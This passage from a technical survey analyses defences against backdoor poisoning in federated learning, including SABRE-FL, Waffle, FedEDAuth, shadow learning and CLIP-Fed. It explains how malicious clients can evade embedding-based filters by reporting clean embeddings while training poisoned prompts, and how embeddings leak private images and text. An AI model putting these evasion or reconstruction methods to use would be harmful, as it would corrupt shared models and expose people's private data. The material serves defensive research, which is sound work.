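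Suppose the attackers who get past the filter close 0.5% of the gap between the current model and a fully backdoored one in each round. If nothing removes the backdoor, it reaches 39% of full strength after 100 rounds and 92% after 500. If honest updates also erase 0.5% of the backdoor each round, it levels off at 50%. The harm from a small number of missed attacks therefore depends on how fast honest training erases the backdoor.

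In the 2022 experiments on handwritten characters, attackers made up 15–45% of the clients in each round. After long training, the attack succeeded 98.7–100% of the time against all nine existing defences tested, including Multi-Krum, FLAME and a filter based on clients' representations.

Its proposed remedy, shadow learning, trains two models. The backbone model learns from every client and probably contains the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass a filter, and the server stops its training early, before the remaining poison has much effect. When the backbone predicts the class that attackers are targeting, the server uses the shadow model's prediction instead. Whenever the data for that class change, the server trains a new shadow model from scratch. Shadow learning kept the attack success rate between 0.7% and 5.0% in the same test, in which the server knew the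 target class.

Missed attackers are a particular problem for detectors that screen clients only once. In Waffle's best result, on CIFAR-10 with 40 attackers, about three attackers remain among the 62 clients left after filtering. The server picks ten clients in each of 500 rounds, so it would include about 240 updates from attackers. SABRE-FL scores clients in every round, but an attacker whose pictures stay the same also keeps the same embeddings, so a detector that misses it once is likely to miss it again.

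The 2022 paper also tested how much detail the filter needs when clients' data differ. With representations of individual pictures from the target class, shadow learning kept the attack success rate between 1.1% and 5.3%. With one average per client for that class, the rate was 3.1–11.1%. When each client sent a single average over all its pictures, the attack succeeded 57–74% of the time. Waffle also reduces each client's dataset to one vector, so it could have the same problem if its designers extend it to backdoors.

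## Whether the server can trust the embeddings and what they reveal

Even a detector that makes no errors fails if clients lie about their embeddings. In SABRE-FL, the client computes both the embeddings that the server checks and the prompt that the server averages. Suppose a client reports embeddings of one set of images and trains its prompt on another. The server then computes its score from images that played no part in training the prompt, so the score can't show whether the prompt is harmful. The score is evidence about the prompt only if something ensures that the client used the same images for both.

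A malicious client has the clean originals of the images to which it added triggers, so it can easily report embeddings of those originals instead. The detector then flags no more images than it would for an honest client. SABRE-FL's ranking makes this worse, because the server still excludes a fixed number of clients. If two of eight clients are malicious and the server excludes two honest ones instead, the attackers' share of the average rises from 25% to 33%.

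### What the three defences assume

Khan and colleagues assume the attacker controls the client's device. The defence still relies on malicious clients to report the true embeddings of their poisoned images, and the paper does not describe any check that they do.

FedEDAuth makes a similar assumption. Lodge and colleagues let the attacker control its data and its training. When a client's embeddings pass, the authentication server issues a verification tag, and the client may then train for 50 passes and send its update. Neither server compares the update with the embeddings. Repeating the check every round does not help if the client reports the same clean images each time.

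Waffle screens clients only once, so a client could also pass the screening honestly and poison its data later. Licciardi and colleagues recommend combining Waffle with robust aggregation, which checks the updates separately.

These assumptions are more reasonable when the client itself is not the attacker. A hospital may not know that a faulty scanner or a dishonest supplier has corrupted its images, and it has no reason to misreport their embeddings. Embedding-based filters are therefore better suited to catching accidental corruption and poisoning by outsiders than to catching clients that lie.

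### Tying the embeddings to the update

Trusted hardware can connect the embeddings to the update. Some processors have a protected area that runs a fixed program and signs the output, which lets the server verify which program produced it. A single program could encode the images, train the prompt on them and sign both results. The client then could not pair clean embeddings with a poisoned prompt or alter the prompt after training. The detector could run in the same program, so the embeddings would never leave the device. However, every client would need such hardware with enough memory for the encoder, and the server would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

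A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. It lets a client convince the server that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. The client would first send a commitment, a short code that fixes its choice of images without revealing them. The client would then prove that the embeddings and the prompt both came from those images.

None of the three defences includes such a proof, so there are no measurements of how much work one would take, but the size of the computation to be proved gives some idea. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters and applies most of them at each of 197 positions in its input. Encoding one picture therefore takes roughly 17 billion multiplications, and encoding 200 takes about 3.4 trillion. Proving a computation usually takes far more work than running it, and the client would also have to prove the prompt's training, in which every step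 passes through the text encoder.

The server could save work by asking for proofs of ten randomly chosen embeddings out of 200. It would miss every false embedding about 5% of the time if 50 were false, and 77% of the time if only five were.

In prompt learning, the server can check the update itself if clients also send labels. Because the encoders are frozen, an image affects the prompt only through its embedding $z_j$ and its label $y_j$. If an honest client takes one training step from the shared prompt $p_t$, its new prompt is

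$$p_k = p_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\nabla_p\,\ell(z_j, y_j; p_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The server knows everything on the right-hand side, so it can compare the result with the prompt it received. For longer training, it can tell the client in which order to use the images and then repeat every step. If the client crops its images at random during training, it has to send new embeddings for each pass.

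This check removes much of the reason for federated learning. A server that can recompute every update could train the prompt without receiving any updates, and the clients' privacy would depend entirely on how much the embeddings and labels reveal. The check also cannot show that the vectors came from images, so a client could invent vectors that pass the detector but still produce a harmful prompt.

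The same check would not work for FedEDAuth because its clients train a ResNet-18 on pixels, so the embeddings do not determine the update. Waffle's summary of a whole dataset contains even less information about a client's update.

### What embeddings reveal about images and text

Khan and colleagues argue that CLIP embeddings are less likely to leak private information because the encoder is frozen and was not trained to retain details of individual images. Lodge and colleagues say that embeddings reveal "very limited information". Freezing the encoder does prevent clients' images from leaving traces in its parameters, but it does not limit what an embedding reveals about the image that produced it.

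SABRE-FL's clients keep their labels private, but the server could recover many of them by classifying the embeddings with the shared prompt. Judging by the model's clean accuracy, the server would probably recover more than 90% of the labels for pets and food but only about a third for aircraft. It could also search the embeddings for anything else that CLIP recognises by writing sentences that describe it.

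Researchers were reconstructing images from the internal features of neural networks by 2016, and image generators have since made the results much more realistic. In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed photographs from CLIP features, and the results showed recognisable faces, clothing, pets and room layouts. In tests on pictures of scenes, the pixels were inaccurate, with a typical error of about a fifth of the full brightness range (an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.6 decibels). But the reconstructions looked similar to the originals, with an average distance of 0.215 on DreamSim, a measure of visual difference on which identical pictures score 0.

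These reconstructions used many vectors per picture, whereas SABRE-FL's clients send only one. The encoder, ViT-L/14, outputs about 260,000 numbers for a standard-size picture, roughly 500 times as many as in a SABRE-FL embedding. A picture reconstructed from a single vector would probably be less faithful.

An embedding can still reveal what the picture shows. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, recovered objects, the relations between them and readable captions from single vectors produced by CLIP and three other families of models. They did not need access to the encoder that produced the vectors. SABRE-FL's server has access to its encoder, which should make recovery easier. The study tested everyday photographs, so the results may not carry over to medical scans or images of computer chips.

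Text embeddings can reveal exact wording. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 attack that recovered more than half of the words in a text, but not their order, and attacks from 2023 onwards that reconstructed whole texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested commercial embedding models on texts of 60–80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They caution that these rates apply to one attack and one set of texts, but the rates are high enough to matter for federated learning on phone keyboards, where each short message could be private.

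FedEDAuth restricts who sees the embeddings by sending them to an independent auditor. Lodge and colleagues conclude that this protects the embeddings from reverse engineering, but the protection depends on the auditor's honesty and the security of its server. The auditor also receives every label.

### Whether Waffle's summaries are safer

Licciardi and colleagues argue that Waffle protects privacy partly because the scattering transform has no inverse, so nobody can reconstruct its input. But a missing inverse means only that different inputs can give the same output. CLIP's encoder has no inverse either, yet its embeddings reveal a great deal. The small size of Waffle's output is better protection, because 16 numbers cannot determine all 3,072 values in a colour picture from CIFAR-10.

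The second argument is that inverting the transform would recover only a statistical summary of the client's data. This is convincing for a client with thousands of varied pictures but less convincing for a client with only a few. If a client has two pictures, for example, the data vary only along the difference between them, and that difference could show the outlines of both. The risk is greater with Waffle's Fourier version, which preserves more detail than the wavelet version.

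### What summaries and noise do to detection

Clients could protect their images by sending only an average embedding, but a filter worked poorly with such averages in the 2022 experiments on backdoor leakage. A client could reveal even less by running the detector itself and sending only the share of images flagged, but the server would have no evidence that the reported share was accurate.

Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. It limits how much a change to one record can alter the probability of any output. The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the limit, and a small $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. A common method adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation

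$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change that one record can make to the output. Two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so $\Delta$ is 2 for a single embedding and $2/n$ for the average of $n$.

The table compares the noise with the effect of a trigger that moves each poisoned picture by 0.3 in a direction the server knows. It uses $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and an $\epsilon$ just below 1.

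| What the client sends | Noise | Shift due to poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Each embedding separately | 9.7 | 0.3 for a poisoned picture |
| Average of 200, 10% poisoned | 0.048 | 0.03 |
| Average of 200, 50% poisoned | 0.048 | 0.15 |
| Average of 2,000, 10% poisoned | 0.005 | 0.03 |

With noise on each embedding, the server would need about 4,000 poisoned pictures from one client before the shift in their average embedding reached twice its standard error. Having each client send a noisy average instead works better for large clients and heavy poisoning, but honest clients' averages also differ from one another. Privacy and detection are hard to reconcile because differential privacy hides the effect of individual pictures, which the detector depends on.

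Athanasiou and colleagues found in their tests that weaker noise, without a formal guarantee, did little for privacy. They added Gaussian noise to CLIP features, then measured how well a classifier recognised scenes and how far reconstructed pictures were from the originals.

| Noise level | Scene accuracy | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 82.7% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 54.4% | 0.44 |
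| 1.0 | 17.4% | 0.68 |

Noise that barely reduced accuracy did not make the reconstructions less faithful. The attacker had not trained on noisy features, and one that had might do better. The tests did not cover poison detection, but noise would probably erase the trace of a faint trigger more easily than information about the type of scene.

In TrustCLIP, Athanasiou and colleagues trained a small network to selectively remove detail from CLIP's features, so that an image generator reconstructs images from them poorly but a classifier still works. In one version, scene accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 82.9%, while the DreamSim distance rose from 0.215 to 0.514. This looks promising for federated learning, but the network suppresses fine texture, which may be where a noise trigger shows up. A server would have to train its detector on the altered features to learn whether it can still detect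 such triggers.

### Filtering clients when updates are hidden

Even without embeddings, an update can reveal something about a client's data, so some federations use secure aggregation. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 1.08, 1.10 and 0.10. After masking, they might send 2.58, 0.30 and −0.60. The server can add these to get the correct total, 2.28, but cannot tell which client had the unusual value. Filters that examine individual updates, such as Krum and FLARE, therefore stop working.

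Filtering by embeddings still works, but the server can no longer check a client's prompt against them. It is also odd to hide the prompt while revealing a description of every picture behind it.

Two protocols allow limited checks on updates the server cannot see. RoFL (2023) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each update stays within a set length. RFLPA (2024) splits updates into secret shares and measures how closely each update's direction matches that of an update from the server's own clean data, as FLTrust does. Both aim to limit poisoning as well as protect privacy, although Licciardi and colleagues describe them as protocols for privacy and not robustness.

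Neither limiting the length of updates nor RFLPA's check reproduces SABRE-FL's test. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, limiting the length of updates reduced the average attack success rate only from 41.5% to 37.1%. RFLPA's check should be more useful, but it is based on FLTrust's, and attacks that resemble honest updates did considerable damage to models protected by FLTrust.

### The cost of sending embeddings

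A prompt of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each contains 8,192 numbers, or about 33 kB at four bytes per number. Embeddings of 200 pictures contain 102,400 numbers and take about 410 kB, 12.5 times as much. With the four-vector prompts that Khan and colleagues use, the embeddings would be 50 times as large as the prompt.

Over 50 rounds, the client would upload about 1.6 MB of prompts. Sending the embeddings once would raise the total to about 2 MB, while sending them every round would raise it to about 22 MB. Both totals are much smaller than the initial download of CLIP. With 10,000 such clients, the server would receive 4.1 GB of embeddings each time they were sent. Waffle's 16 numbers take only 64 bytes per client.

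For most clients, privacy is therefore a stronger objection than bandwidth.

### Repairing the model with CLIP on the server

If clients are not allowed to send embeddings, the server can instead use CLIP to repair the shared model. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, CLIP-Fed, which, like FLARE, needs only the clients' ordinary updates.

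The server first builds its own dataset. A multimodal model generates pictures of each class from descriptions such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves". To prepare for backdoors, the server adds visible triggers to clean pictures and finds the range of frequencies that the triggers change most. It then adds noise in that range to the generated pictures without changing their labels.

In each round, the server clusters the clients' models, keeps a cluster containing at least half of them and averages its members. It then repairs the average in two steps. It first trains the model's feature extractor to produce vectors close to CLIP's image and text embeddings for the correct class. It then trains the whole model to imitate CLIP's predictions by minimising

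$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(y, l_{\text{global}}) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(l_{\text{clip}}\,\Vert\, l_{\text{global}})$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises differences between the model's predictions and CLIP's. Both steps are meant to break the association between the trigger and the attacker's class.

Gai and colleagues tested CLIP-Fed with 100 clients and unevenly split data. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, averaged over four backdoor attacks. CIFAR-10-LT is a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. FedCPA compares clients by their most important parameters.

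| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 78.5% / 55.0% | 71.4% / 43.4% | 44.3% / 53.7% |
| FLAME | 72.3% / 3.6% | 68.6% / 5.4% | 44.2% / 10.3% |
| FedCPA | 77.7% / 19.8% | 72.0% / 3.8% | 48.3% / 0.9% |
| CLIP-Fed | 80.2% / 1.6% | 72.5% / 2.5% | 45.3% / 0.3% |

CLIP-Fed has the lowest attack success rate on all three datasets. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 7.92 points higher than FLAME's, which is the paper's headline gain, and 1.8 points higher than that of plain averaging. On CIFAR-100, CLIP-Fed is three points less accurate than FedCPA, whose attack success rate is already below 1%.

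The repair is most useful when there are many attackers. With 40% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10-LT, a patch-trigger attack succeeded 4.9% of the time against CLIP-Fed, 10.6% against FLAME and 96.5% against FedCPA. Gai and colleagues claim that attack success stays below 2% with every version of CLIP they tried, but their main results show 2.8% for the same type of attack on CIFAR-10.

CLIP-Fed needs no client images, but the server must generate realistic pictures of every class, and CLIP must recognise them. Both are easier for frogs and aeroplanes than for aircraft variants or medical scans. The server also adjusts the generated pictures to match the statistics of the target dataset, and Gai and colleagues do not explain where it gets those statistics. CLIP-Fed's simulated triggers are visible patches, so the results provide little evidence of how it would handle the faint noise that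 SABRE-FL targets. The clients trained a ResNet-18, and the method has not yet been tried on prompts.

CLIP-Fed's clustering step requires an honest majority. It also requires access to each client's update, so CLIP-Fed as tested is incompatible with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. The repair steps need only the averaged model and could run without the clustering. When Gai and colleagues removed one repair step at a time, the success rate of the patch attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.6% to between 6.3% and 7.4%. They kept the clustering in every test, so it is unknown how well repair alone would protect a federation with hidden updates.
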